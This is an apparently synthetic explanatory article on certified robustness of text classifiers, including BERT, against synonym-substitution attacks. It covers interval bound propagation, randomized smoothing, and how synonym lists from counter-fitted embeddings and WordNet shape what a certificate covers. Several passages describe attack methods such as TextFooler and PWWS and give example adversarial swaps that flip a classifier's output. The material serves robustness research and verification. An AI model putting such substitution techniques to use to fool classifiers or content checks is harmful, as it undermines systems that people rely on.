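# How the choice of synonym set determines what a text robustness certificate promises

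## What does a certificate against synonym substitution promise?

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of writing and outputs one label from a fixed list. Given a film review, it might output "positive" or "negative". Given two sentences, it might output that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. Neural networks do both tasks well on ordinary text, but small changes of wording can change their output. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a classifier that correctly labelled a review negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

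One response is to search for such swaps and train the classifier on the ones found. But a failed search is weak evidence that none exist. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a sentiment classifier to withstand typing errors, then attacked it with HotFlip, a standard search for harmful substitutions. With up to three typos per sentence, the classifier got 74.9% of the test sentences right. When they tried every possible combination of typos, the figure fell to 25.8%. A robustness certificate avoids relying on a search because it is a proof about every altered text in a stated set, including those that no attack has found.

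### The set that the proof covers

Write $x$ for the input sentence. For each position $i$, the substitution set $S(x,i)$ lists the words that may stand there, the original word included. Researchers take these lists from word embeddings (numerical representations of words) or from reference collections such as WordNet and the Paraphrase Database. The allowed set $B(x)$ then holds every sentence formed by choosing one listed word at each position:

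$$B(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

The choices are independent, so the sizes multiply. Take the four-word review "the film was good", with invented lists. "The" and "was" have no substitutes, "film" may become "movie" or "cinema", and "good" may become "nice", "great" or "bad". The set sizes are 1, 3, 1 and 4, and $B(x)$ holds 1 × 3 × 1 × 4 = 12 sentences. ("Cinema" and "bad" are poor synonyms here, but nothing in the definition keeps them out.)

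Twelve sentences are few enough to check one by one, but the allowed set for a longer text can be far too large for that. For IMDB, a collection of film reviews that can run to hundreds of words, Jia and colleagues counted a median of $10^{31}$ allowed versions per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. A computer that checked a billion versions a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

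Some researchers cap the number of swaps. Huang and colleagues allowed at most $\delta$ swaps per sentence. With their synonym lists, the largest set of allowed sentences in the test data had 49 members for one swap, 674 for two and 5,136 for three. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also includes a cap in its definition, but the cap in its experiments was the full length of the text, so every word could change at once.

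If $y$ is the correct label of $x$ and $f$ is the classifier, a certificate is a proof that

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for all } x' \in B(x).$$

A certificate covers only one input, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Some definitions don't require the label to be correct. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) requires only that $f(x') = f(x)$ throughout the set, so a classifier that always gives the same wrong label there also meets the condition.

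### Two ways to get the proof

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proves the statement without listing the sentences. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it on image classifiers, and the two 2019 papers applied it to text. A network represents each word as a vector of numbers. In the version of Jia and colleagues, IBP takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over all the words in $S(x,i)$, which gives a box around their vectors. It then computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit when the inputs can lie anywhere in their boxes. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no sentence in $B(x)$ can change the prediction. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice,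 however many combinations of words there are.

A missing IBP certificate is not evidence that a model is fragile, because IBP can fail on a robust classifier when its boxes include points that match no allowed word. Suppose one position allows two words, with vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the network outputs the correct label whenever $1.5 - a - b$ is above zero, where $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates. Both words score 0.5, so both are safe. But the box around them also contains the point (1, 1), which is not the vector of any word and scores −0.5, so IBP yields no certificate. Jia and colleagues trained an IMDB classifier on randomly reworded reviews. It stayed correct on 35.2% of the test reviews under their attack, while IBP certified 0.3%, and its true robustness lies somewhere between those numbers. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*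 (2022), IBP gave no usable result for BERT, a pretrained language model with many layers, because the intervals grow exponentially from layer to layer.

Randomized smoothing avoids the depth problem by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived a tight guarantee for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and Ye and colleagues developed a version for word substitution. The method takes any classifier $f$, runs it on many copies of the input with words replaced at random, and outputs the label with the most votes. The random copies of $x$ and the random copies of a covered sentence $x'$ overlap, which limits how far their vote shares can differ, so a wide enough winning margin at $x$ guarantees the same winner everywhere in $B(x)$. The guarantee applies only to the voted classifier, and a single run of $f$ may still misclassify a covered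 sentence. Because the vote shares are estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated statistical confidence.

Ye and colleagues compute a number $q$, the most that any allowed combination of swaps can shift a label's share of the vote. In a review where ten words have synonyms, and each word shares 95% of its random replacements with the synonym swapped in for it, $q$ is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40. The certificate requires that the winning label's share, minus the runner-up's share and $2q$, exceed an allowance for sampling error. With their settings (5,000 random copies, a 1% error level) and two labels, the allowance is about 0.046. A vote of 95% to 5% just passes, because 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.80 is 0.10. A vote of 90% to 10% gives about 0, so the method issues no certificate, though the voted classifier may well be robust.

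The 1% is the risk, on each input, of certifying a voted classifier that does not qualify. In the smoothing papers that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues survey in *NLP Verification* (2024), this error level ranges from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of random copies from 5,000 to 30,050. The vote at run time is also a sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can push the vote close to a tie, making their prediction procedure abstain often, even where the certificate is valid.

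### The sentences that readers accept

Both methods take the lists as given, so none of this depends on what a synonym is. Assessing whether a list is good requires a different kind of set, based on readers' judgement. Let $V_{\text{label}}(x)$ be the set of sentences for which readers accept that $y$ is still the right answer to the task, and $V_{\text{meaning}}(x)$ the set of sentences they accept as still meaning what $x$ means. A swap is label-preserving if the resulting sentence belongs to $V_{\text{label}}(x)$, and meaning-preserving if it belongs to $V_{\text{meaning}}(x)$.

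Keeping the meaning is usually the stricter demand. "The film was great" is higher praise than "the film was good", so the meaning has moved, but both are positive reviews. A real case comes from the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print in their appendix. A fan who could not wait "till" a film came out on DVD now cannot wait "unless" it does. The review is still plainly enthusiastic, and the sentence has stopped making sense. (The order can reverse in tasks about wording itself. If the task is to tell formal from informal writing, replacing "children" with "kids" keeps the meaning and may change the label.)

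How much the two demands differ depends on the task. In sentiment analysis, a substitution can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label, because many different statements about a film are all positive. In natural language inference, a small change in meaning is more likely to change the label. If someone baked a good cake, it follows that the cake was good, but not that it was the best. Casadio and colleagues give this swap, "good" to "best", as one that can change whether one sentence entails another, and they add that only some papers on text verification try to deal with the problem.

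A changed text may keep its label, take a different one, or have no correct label because the task does not apply to it. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) defines an idealized Oracle that always solves the task correctly and rejects any text to which the task does not apply, such as a recipe for mushroom risotto submitted as a film review. $V_{\text{label}}(x)$ contains the texts that the Oracle accepts and labels $y$, so it excludes every text the Oracle rejects. Word swaps do produce such texts, or fragments of them. In the same fan's review from the appendix by Jia and colleagues, "incredible how the did it" (the typo is the reviewer's) became "unthinkable how the am it".

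Here is one reasonable reading of the twelve sentences from the invented example:

| | good | nice | great | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the film was…** | same meaning | same meaning | same label only | opposite label |
| **the movie was…** | same meaning | same meaning | same label only | opposite label |
| **the cinema was…** | about a building | about a building | about a building | about a building |

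Six sentences keep the label, and four of those also keep the meaning. Two reverse the label, and the last four are no longer film reviews. Another reader might object that "nice" is fainter praise than "good", or might read "cinema" as a word for films in general. We can tell whether a sentence belongs to $B(x)$ by looking words up, but whether it belongs to either $V$ depends on whom we ask and how much disagreement we tolerate.

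### Where the two sets come apart

Half of the allowed set in this example lies outside $V_{\text{label}}(x)$. For two of those six sentences, the certificate requires the wrong label, since it exists only if the classifier outputs "positive" for "the film was bad". Including "bad" in the set is realistic. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska observe that "good" and "bad" are often close together in word embeddings, which position words based on the contexts in which they appear, and they warn that the usual definitions do not prevent a swap from violating the task.

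The opposite mismatch occurs when the allowed set lacks a sentence that readers accept. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give the example of the review "the movie was good". Robustness around it can cover "the film was nice", but not "an enjoyable thriller". Better synonym lists could not add this paraphrase, because substitution keeps the number of words fixed, and the paraphrase has three words while the original has four. Other paraphrases are missing only because a list is short. For example, "the film was enjoyable" would enter the twelve-sentence set if someone added "enjoyable" to the substitutes for "good". The certificate guarantees nothing about sentences outside $B(x)$, so the classifier may handle all of them correctly or none.

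Both mismatches can be present at once, as they are in the example, and correcting one does not correct the other. The same difficulty also arises without word lists. Casadio and colleagues, who call it the "embedding gap", study certificates for whole regions of an embedding space drawn around machine-generated paraphrases of a question. When the language model Vicuna was asked to rephrase a user's question about whether the other party is human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If a certified region contained this sentence, the certificate would prove that the classifier treats the sentence as a question about being human, although it is not one.

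A certificate can cover texts that its synonym set would never produce. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a method for large language models, makes random copies of the input with substitutes from WordNet and embeddings, then discards the copies that drift in meaning. The synonyms affect the vote, but the theorem covers every text that differs from the input in at most $d$ words, whatever those words are. With $d = 1$, that includes "the film was awful".

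### Larger and smaller sets

If a classifier has a certificate for $B(x)$ and someone then removes the bad entries from the lists, the certificate still holds for the smaller set $C(x)$ that remains. This is because $C(x)$ lies inside $B(x)$, so whatever is true of every member of $B(x)$ is true of every member of $C(x)$. In the example, a proof for all twelve sentences also covers the six that keep the label.

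Researchers often rely on the fact that a certificate for one set of substitutions also covers every smaller set inside it. Huang and colleagues verify a larger region than the one they care about because it is easier to compute with, and the boxes in interval bound propagation (IBP) work the same way. Jia and colleagues train against all the neighbours of each word, then at test time certify the smaller set that remains after a language model has removed implausible swaps.

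The inference does not work in reverse, so a proof for the six good sentences does not cover the other six. It also requires containment, which for full product sets means that at every position the certified list includes every word in the other list. A longer list is not enough. If one list for "film" is {film, movie} and another is {film, picture, flick}, a certificate for the longer list does not cover "movie". Certificates with different kinds of limit can also fail to imply each other. A certificate against any two changed words covers "the film was awful" but not a sentence with three harmless synonyms, while a certificate over a full product of synonym lists covers the second sentence but not the first. The argument also assumes a fixed classifier, because retraining on new lists produces a different network that the old proof does not cover.

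If the list includes "bad", as in the table above, a classifier that reads "the film was bad" correctly cannot have the certificate. A longer list is therefore not always the safer choice, even though a certificate for a set that included all of $V_{\text{label}}(x)$ would cover every sentence readers accept.

The proof is sound whichever synonym list it uses. If "film" has the substitutes "banana" and "Tuesday", IBP still computes a box around the three word vectors, and any resulting certificate is true of every sentence those substitutions produce. Jia and colleagues ran a similar experiment for another purpose. They made up sequences of words in which the label depends only on whether the first word equals the last, and they let every word in between become any word in the vocabulary. Their trained network was certified on all 1,000 test sequences. The swaps didn't need to be synonyms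 to preserve the label, because the task was constructed so that the middle words don't affect it. Nobody has such a construction for film reviews, so the link between $B(x)$ and $V_{\text{label}}(x)$ has to come from outside the proof.

### What the first authors said they had proved

Jia and colleagues state their goal as robustness to "label-preserving" changes, the looser of the two demands. They chose $S(x,i)$ so that an altered sentence is "likely to be grammatical and have the same label", and they cite as evidence human judgements that Alzantot and colleagues collected in 2018 for a similar set of swaps. But the certificate holds "for all" altered versions, so it also covers any whose label changes. If 99% of the altered versions of a median IMDB review kept their label, about $10^{29}$ would not.

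Ye and colleagues set a stricter standard for their lists. They expect every covered sentence to have the same meaning for human readers, but they don't test this. In their abstract, they describe a guarantee against "any possible synonymous word substitution", although their theorem covers only the substitutions in a given table. They are more exact in their conclusion, where they leave attacks that use words outside the list to future work. Huang and colleagues start from changes that are "semantically invariant" and then verify against a written specification, which allows up to $\delta$ swaps from their lists. They print an example of a covered swap that flipped a classifier's output, in which a film that "fails loudly in execution" instead "fails aloud".

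Wang and colleagues still open their 2025 paper by calling synonym substitutions meaning-preserving. They illustrate the danger with an example in which "polite" replaces "thoughtful" in a description of an airline's response to delayed flights. They call the two words near-synonyms, but a passenger might find a response polite without finding it thoughtful.

In their conclusion, Jia and colleagues describe this type of robustness as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" property of models that truly understand language. It is not sufficient because the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside $B(x)$, and it is necessary only if every sentence in $B(x)$ keeps its label. A person with perfect English, tested on the twelve sentences above, would call "the film was bad" negative and so would not qualify for the certificate.

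## How are synonym sets taken from counter-fitted word embeddings, and what is in them?

Ordinary word embeddings tend to place "good" near "bad" because methods such as GloVe derive each word's vector from its contexts, and opposites appear in almost the same contexts. One reviewer can call an ending good and another can call it bad, so the surrounding words do little to distinguish the two.

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of some words in GloVe. For "expensive" they are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and two of these, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", have the opposite meaning. For "east" they are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast", which are all different directions. The researchers were building dialogue systems, where a program that confuses "cheap"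 with "expensive" recommends the wrong restaurants. Counter-fitting, their method for correcting the word vectors, later became a common source of word lists for attacks on text classifiers, and then for certificates.

### How counter-fitting moves the vectors

Counter-fitting starts from finished vectors and two lists of word pairs, one of synonyms ($S$) and one of antonyms ($A$). It measures the distance between two words as $d(u,v) = 1 - \cos(u,v)$, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It then shifts the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties. With $\tau(x) = \max(0, x)$, and primes for the new vectors, the penalties are:

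$$\text{antonyms: } \sum_{(u,w)\in A} \tau\big(1 - d(u',w')\big)$$

$$\text{synonyms: } \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d(u',w')$$

$$\text{old neighbourhoods: } \sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)} \tau\big(d(i',j') - d(i,j)\big)$$

An antonym pair with a cosine of 0.7 has a distance of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.7. The penalty falls to zero once the vectors are at a right angle, so the method doesn't push antonyms to point in opposite directions. A synonym pair with the same cosine has a penalty of 0.3, which reaches zero only when the two vectors point the same way.

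Without the third penalty, the method could satisfy the lists but lose the other information in the vectors. $N(i)$ is the set of words that started within 0.2 of word $i$, and the penalty applies only when one of them ends up further from word $i$ than it started. The three penalties have equal weight, and the procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop.

The synonym pairs come from word pairs that the Paraphrase Database labels as equivalent. The antonym pairs come from pairs the same database labels "exclusion" and from WordNet, where Mrkšić and colleagues counted two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed. They did not use WordNet's synonyms. For a vocabulary of 76,427 words, this gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs. This coverage is thin, since even if no word appeared in two synonym pairs, the pairs would include only 63,656 words and leave more than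 12,000 without a listed synonym. Where neither list mentions a pair, the third penalty tends to keep words that were already close together near each other, whether or not they are synonyms.

After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer contains opposites, but it includes the verb "afford". The neighbours of "British" no longer include "American" and "Australian", but now include "London" and "BBC". These words are associated with "British" but are not synonyms, so replacing "British" with "BBC" in a sentence about a British actor does not preserve its meaning.

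Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, which contains word pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with those ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram-SL999, a set of vectors already trained on the Paraphrase Database. Individual human raters averaged 0.78. For Paragram, WordNet's antonyms alone produced the whole gain. Of the eight pairs whose similarity Paragram had most overrated, counter-fitting corrected four, including "sunset" and "sunrise". The remaining errors included "groom" and "bride", and "dinner" and "breakfast". A good correlation across many pairs is not enough for a certificate, because a certificate depends on every word on a synonym list.

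The first two penalties treat each pair in isolation, which is a technical weakness. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor, Attract-Repel, which also accounts for each pair's position relative to other words. The synonym lists behind the best-known certificates still use the 2016 method.

It is sometimes unclear which vectors people are using. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, describe counter-fitting GloVe vectors. But the high-scoring file that Mrkšić distributes came from Paragram vectors, and the code of Jia and colleagues downloads that file. In TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, a function with "GLOVE" in its name loads the Paragram version.

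### From a neighbourhood to a list

An embedding gives a similarity for every pair of words, so someone has to decide where a list stops. There are two usual controls, a cap on the number of neighbours and a limit on how far away they may be. Alzantot and colleagues, whose attack Jia and colleagues took as their starting point, used both. They took the 8 nearest neighbours and dropped any at a distance above 0.5. (They then applied a language model to remove words that didn't fit the context.)

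They measured ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, while other researchers set a minimum cosine. For vectors of length 1 the two are interchangeable:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2(1 - \cos(u,v))$$

A limit of 0.5 on distance requires a cosine of at least 0.875, while the same limit on squared distance requires only 0.75. The difference matters because published descriptions and code do not always use the same form.

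| Rule | Most neighbours | Limit as stated | Minimum cosine, for unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 | distance 0.5 | 0.875 |
| The same attack in TextAttack | 8 | squared distance 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Jia and colleagues | 8 | a distance, no figure given | unknown |
| Ye and colleagues | no cap | cosine 0.8 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler, as described | 50 | cosine 0.7 | 0.7 |
| TextFooler, as released | 50 | cosine 0.5 | 0.5 |

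The second row comes from the settings printed in *TextAttack* (2020), where the limit is called "max_mse_dist". "MSE" normally stands for mean squared error, but the library's code adds up the squared differences without averaging them. If it averaged them over the 300 coordinates, a limit of 0.5 would admit every word in the vocabulary, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is at most 4. TextAttack's version of the attack by Jia and colleagues sets the same limit on the squared distance, but the comment directly above it describes it as a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

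The published figure of 0.5 could mean that a word's neighbours lie within 29 degrees of it or within 41 degrees, so anyone who rebuilds the lists from a description may certify a different set. Jia and colleagues supply a file of neighbours with their code, so readers can use those lists without rebuilding them.

TextFooler is an attack, so its synonym lists carry no guarantee, but researchers have studied them closely. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and reported a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, which they chose by experiment to balance variety against similarity. TextAttack's developers examined the released code and found a minimum of 0.5, which raises the largest allowed angle between a word and its substitute from 46 degrees to 60. The OpenAttack library also defaults to 50 neighbours and a threshold of 0.5, but its threshold is a maximum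 Euclidean distance, equivalent to a minimum cosine of 0.875 for unit vectors.

Ye and colleagues also apply "all-but-the-top", a step that removes directions most of the vectors share, so a cosine of 0.8 afterwards is a slightly different requirement from 0.8 before. Even without this step, their lists would be hard to compare with those of Jia and colleagues. If a word has twelve neighbours with a cosine above 0.8, the cosine rule admits all twelve, while a cap of 8 leaves out four. If the capped rule has a limit of 0.75, a word with few close neighbours can have a substitute at 0.77 that the cosine rule leaves out. Neither rule's lists always contain the other's, so a certificate for one does not carry over to the other.

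### Lists that work in only one direction

The cosine between "film" and "flick" is the same in either order, so a pure cosine threshold that lets "flick" replace "film" also lets "film" replace "flick". Ye and colleagues state this symmetry as an assumption, which their rule always satisfies.

A cap on the number of neighbours can break the symmetry. For example, if "flick", "film" and "movie" lie on an arc at 0, 20 and 30 degrees, and each word can have only one neighbour, then "flick" lists "film" but "film" lists "movie". With a cap of eight, the same thing happens whenever a word on the edge of a crowded region lists a word near the middle that has eight others closer to it. Claveau, Kijak and Ferret improved the neighbour lists in their automatically built thesauruses by checking whether each link ran both ways.

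This means a certificate's guarantee can depend on which of two synonyms the writer chose. A certificate for "the flick was good" would cover "the film was good", but a certificate for the second sentence would not cover the first.

### What kinds of words get in

Jia and colleagues print randomly chosen reviews on which their attack succeeded. The attack could use only words in the substitution sets, so a certificate for one of these reviews would have had to cover every swap shown. Some of the swaps are reasonable, such as "the biggest letdown" becoming "the greatest letdown" and "the most annoying character" becoming "the most exasperating character".

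Other swaps would work in a different sentence. "Badly written" becomes "desperately written", presumably because people can need something badly or desperately. "Stale" writing becomes "obsolete", and "the latest mall fashions" become "the last mall fashions". Such sense mismatches are hard to avoid when a single vector represents all of a word's senses. "Worst" becomes "toughest" in more than one review, so that a bad Christmas film is "not the toughest movie I ever saw". Some swaps also change a word's form, as when "catch phrases" becomes "captures phrases". The attack selected swaps that broke the classifier, so these examples are not a fair sample of the lists, but the lists do allow them.

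In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) counted the kinds of words in these sets. They started from an existing collection of TextFooler's attacks on AG News, a set of news items that a classifier sorts into four topics. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they took the 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding and sorted them automatically. They used a program to guess the word's sense in the sentence, then took the synonyms for that sense, the synonyms for other senses, and the antonyms from WordNet. They generated the inflected and derived forms with other software.

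| Kind of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Inflected or derived form of the same word | 1.55 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

By this count, fewer than one neighbour in a hundred is a synonym in the right sense, and about nine in ten have no relation to the original word that the procedure detects. Lists generated by the language model BERT were worse, with 0.08 or 0.14 right-sense synonyms, depending on the method, and a few antonyms.

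The count of zero antonyms is limited evidence that the synonym sets contain no opposites, because Chiang and Lee looked for antonyms in WordNet, the same source Mrkšić and colleagues used to choose which antonym pairs to push apart. Chiang and Lee would have counted a pair of opposites that WordNet doesn't record under "none of these".

The 27.22 figure also needs care because counter-fitting took its synonyms from the Paraphrase Database, while the count takes them from WordNet. The last row therefore includes any usable pairs found only in the Paraphrase Database. Chiang and Lee consider words in that row unlikely to preserve the meaning, and say the examples in their appendix are mostly unrelated words. They may well be right about most words in the row, but no human readers judged these words, so 27.22 is not a measured rate of invalid swaps. Some of the guesses about word sense will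 also be wrong, so some words will be counted in the wrong one of the first two rows.

A larger problem is that 30 neighbours with no distance limit is a looser rule than most certificates use. Synonyms probably cluster near the top of the ranking, so a list of 8 should have a better mix, but the averages cap how much better. The nearest 8 words cannot contain more synonyms than the nearest 30, so they contain at most 1.23 on average, counting every sense. Even if the 8 also included all the inflected and derived forms, 5.22 words, or 65% of the list, would still fall in the last row. A distance limit could improve the mix further by shortening the list, perhaps to one or two good words, or to none. The cap may also not hold for other words, because this count covered only words that TextFooler chose to attack in news stories.

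### Chains of neighbours

Jia and colleagues considered having a classifier give each word the same vector as all its neighbours in their lists, so that no swap could affect it and no proof by interval bounds would be necessary. But those neighbours would also have to share a vector with their own neighbours, and so on along the chain. In their vocabulary of 50,000 words, this put 19,122 words into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so the classifier could not tell these words apart.

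A chain of synonyms can connect opposites even though counter-fitting pushes them apart, because the similarity limit applies to each step and not to the whole chain. If neighbouring words in a chain have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the similarity between the first and last words can be as low as 0.28 after two steps and −0.35 after three. In an invented example, a chain might run from "good" through "decent", "passable", "mediocre" and "poor" to "bad", and no single step looks unreasonable.

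The certified set excludes this chaining. Jia and colleagues define each substitution set from the original sentence and allow one swap per position. If "decent" is on the list for "good", and "passable" is on the list for "decent" only, then a certificate for "the film was good" covers "the film was decent" but not "the film was passable". This was a deliberate change from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which looked up neighbours in the already altered text and so could replace the same word repeatedly, letting the meaning drift. The figure of 19,122 is therefore not evidence that these certificates treat "good" and "terrible" as interchangeable.

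The chains do limit how many certificates a useful classifier can have. A chain can turn "the film was good" into "the film was terrible" by changing the last word one link at a time. A classifier that gets both ends right must change its answer at some link. The two sentences at that link differ by one word, and at least one of those words is on the other's list, so at least one of the sentences cannot have a certificate. The language-model filter may remove some links, which could break the chain. The missing certificate does little harm if the answer changes around "passable", where readers would also hesitate. Certified accuracy can still be high, because it counts only the test inputs, and few of those need be near a change in the answer.

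Ye and colleagues include only direct neighbours in their certified lists, but they use chains to make the random copies on which the classifier votes. For each word, they gather every word that a chain can reach and keep up to 100 of them, those with the highest cosine similarity to the original. If a chained group has fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the same pool of replacements. The random copies are then drawn in the same way whichever of those words the writer used, so the voted classifier cannot distinguish between them. For small groups, this is the shortcut that Jia and colleagues rejected for the whole vocabulary. The certificate therefore covers swaps inside such a group without using up any of the voting margin.

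When Ye and colleagues raised the limit on the pool's size from 100 words to 1,000, their IMDB classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.09% to 67.54%, and its certified accuracy fell from 81.16% to 65.13%. The certified lists were the same in both cases.

### Words with no neighbours

At the other extreme, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours, including 79% of the words outside the giant class. The substitution set for such a word contains only the word itself, so a certificate guarantees nothing about changes at that position. If a sentence consists entirely of these words, its allowed set contains only the original sentence, and the certificate shows only that the classifier labelled it correctly.

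Counting dictionary entries overstates the effect on real text, because a rare word counts as much as a common one. The median review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions, so the number of words that can change is between about 33, if each has the full eight substitutes, and about 103, if each has only one. The average IMDB review has 215 words, according to Jin and colleagues.

A classifier can also gain certificates without becoming any less sensitive to synonyms by basing its decisions on isolated words, which have no substitutes. Jia and colleagues saw this danger for words missing from the counter-fitted vocabulary, which have no substitutes either. They noted that relying on such words is a "valid way to achieve high certified accuracy" but not a valid robustness strategy in general, and they deleted those words from every review before classification. The 24,389 isolated words are in the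 vocabulary, so they were not deleted, and training for certified accuracy still rewards a classifier for relying on them.

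## What do WordNet and the Paraphrase Database supply instead?

WordNet and the Paraphrase Database (PPDB) list particular pairs of words rather than giving every pair a degree of similarity. Lexicographers compiled WordNet by hand. A program extracted PPDB's pairs from translated texts, finding many more pairs than the lexicographers did but also making many more mistakes.

### Synonyms sorted by sense

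WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a group of words that share one sense. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets. "Recommend" shares one synset with "commend", for the sense "express a good opinion of", and another with "urge" and "advocate", for the sense "push for something". Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs have separate synsets, so the noun "study" and the verb "study" are never in the same one.

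George Miller and his WordNet colleagues defined synonymy by a substitution test. In its strictest form, two words are synonyms only if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true, and hardly any pair of English words passes. They settled for a weaker form, in which two words are synonyms in a given context if swapping them there doesn't change whether the statement is true. Their example was "plank" and "board", which can be swapped in most talk of carpentry but not when "board" means a committee.

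This test suits a certificate because a substitution set also belongs to one position in one sentence. The right substitutes for "recommend" in a film review are the other members of the synset for the sense the reviewer meant. But WordNet doesn't identify which sense a particular review uses, so someone has to work that out, and most attack software skips that step.

The WordNet word-swap module in TextAttack, an attack library, looks up every synset that contains a word and pools their members. It removes the original word and any multiword phrases, but it doesn't check the sense or the part of speech. For "recommend" in the review "I highly recommend it", the module gives "commend", "urge" and "advocate". Chiang and Lee, who use this example, accept only "commend". "I highly advocate it" is still praise, so that swap may preserve the label, but "I highly urge it" is barely idiomatic. A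 certificate built on the pooled list would have to cover all three.

Pooling is still common. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) takes its synonyms from WordNet through NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, and mentions no check on sense. One of its example swaps replaces "Average" with "average". *SemAttack* (2022) applies a partial filter, keeping only the synonyms that share the most common part of speech in a word's WordNet entries. This removes some ungrammatical swaps, but the filter does not check how the word is used in the sentence. If most of the entries for a word are nouns, it keeps the nouns even where the writer used the word as a verb.

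Pooled lists also have a problem with word endings, because WordNet stores base forms. Chiang and Lee had to strip word endings before comparing BERT's suggestions with WordNet. In a headline about a team that sets a launch date, for example, BERT might suggest "defines" for "sets", but WordNet has only "define". TextAttack's module inserts the stored form unchanged, which would produce "Team define Launch Date". It can also replace "sets" with "set", since the two are different strings.

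### How often the sense is wrong

Chiang and Lee measured the effect of pooling on PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack that Ren, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019). For each word, PWWS tries every WordNet synonym, without filtering out those that fit badly, and selects the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It then ranks the words by the size of that reduction and by how much the classifier relies on each word, and swaps them in that order until the predicted label changes.

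Chiang and Lee took 4,140 successful PWWS attacks from an existing collection. The attacks targeted a BERT classifier for AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics, and swapped 26,600 words in total. Chiang and Lee counted 20.2% of the substitutes as synonyms of the original word in the sense used, 75.4% as synonyms in another sense, and 3.8% as inflected or derived forms.

To avoid choosing examples that suited their argument, they print the first and last attacks in the collection. In one, "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" becomes "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". "Profits" and "bailiwick" are synonyms of the nouns "win" and "study", but the headline uses "wins" and "study" as verbs. Later in the same item, "A company" becomes "amp company", evidently because "A" is also the symbol for the ampere. In the other attack, a scientist's analysis of a poisoned politician's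 "blood" becomes an analysis of his "lineage".

The swaps that Ren and colleagues chose to print are better, such as "nuclear" to "atomic" and "hilarious" to "uproarious". But another changes "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell" in a favourable film review. The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and some readers might well read the altered review as negative too.

The 75.4% depends on senses that NLTK assigned automatically. If NLTK chose the wrong sense of "recommend" in the film review, "urge" would count as a match and "commend" as a mismatch. WordNet's senses are also finely divided, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense can still fit the sentence. An appendix to the same paper divides the same 26,600 swaps slightly differently, with 16.2% in the right sense, 73.2% in another sense, and 6.7% that fit none of the categories. In attacks on three other classifiers,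 a similar share of the swaps, between 70% and 75%, were in the wrong sense.

These swaps are also not a random sample of the lists, because an attack, PWWS, selected them. A word from the wrong sense probably disturbs a classifier more than a true synonym does, so PWWS will tend to select it, and the share of such words in the lists themselves may be lower. In the list for "recommend", the share is two out of three. A wrong sense also doesn't necessarily change the label. After the swaps, the story about the poisoned politician has the scientist analysing his lineage, which no longer makes sense, but the story is still world news.

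The counts leave out one kind of swap from the original attack. Ren and colleagues also let PWWS replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another. They chose the name of that type that appeared most often in texts with other labels. Moving an event to a different country makes a news report false, though Ren and colleagues describe the change in meaning as slight. TextAttack's version of PWWS, which produced the collection that Chiang and Lee examined, omits these swaps.

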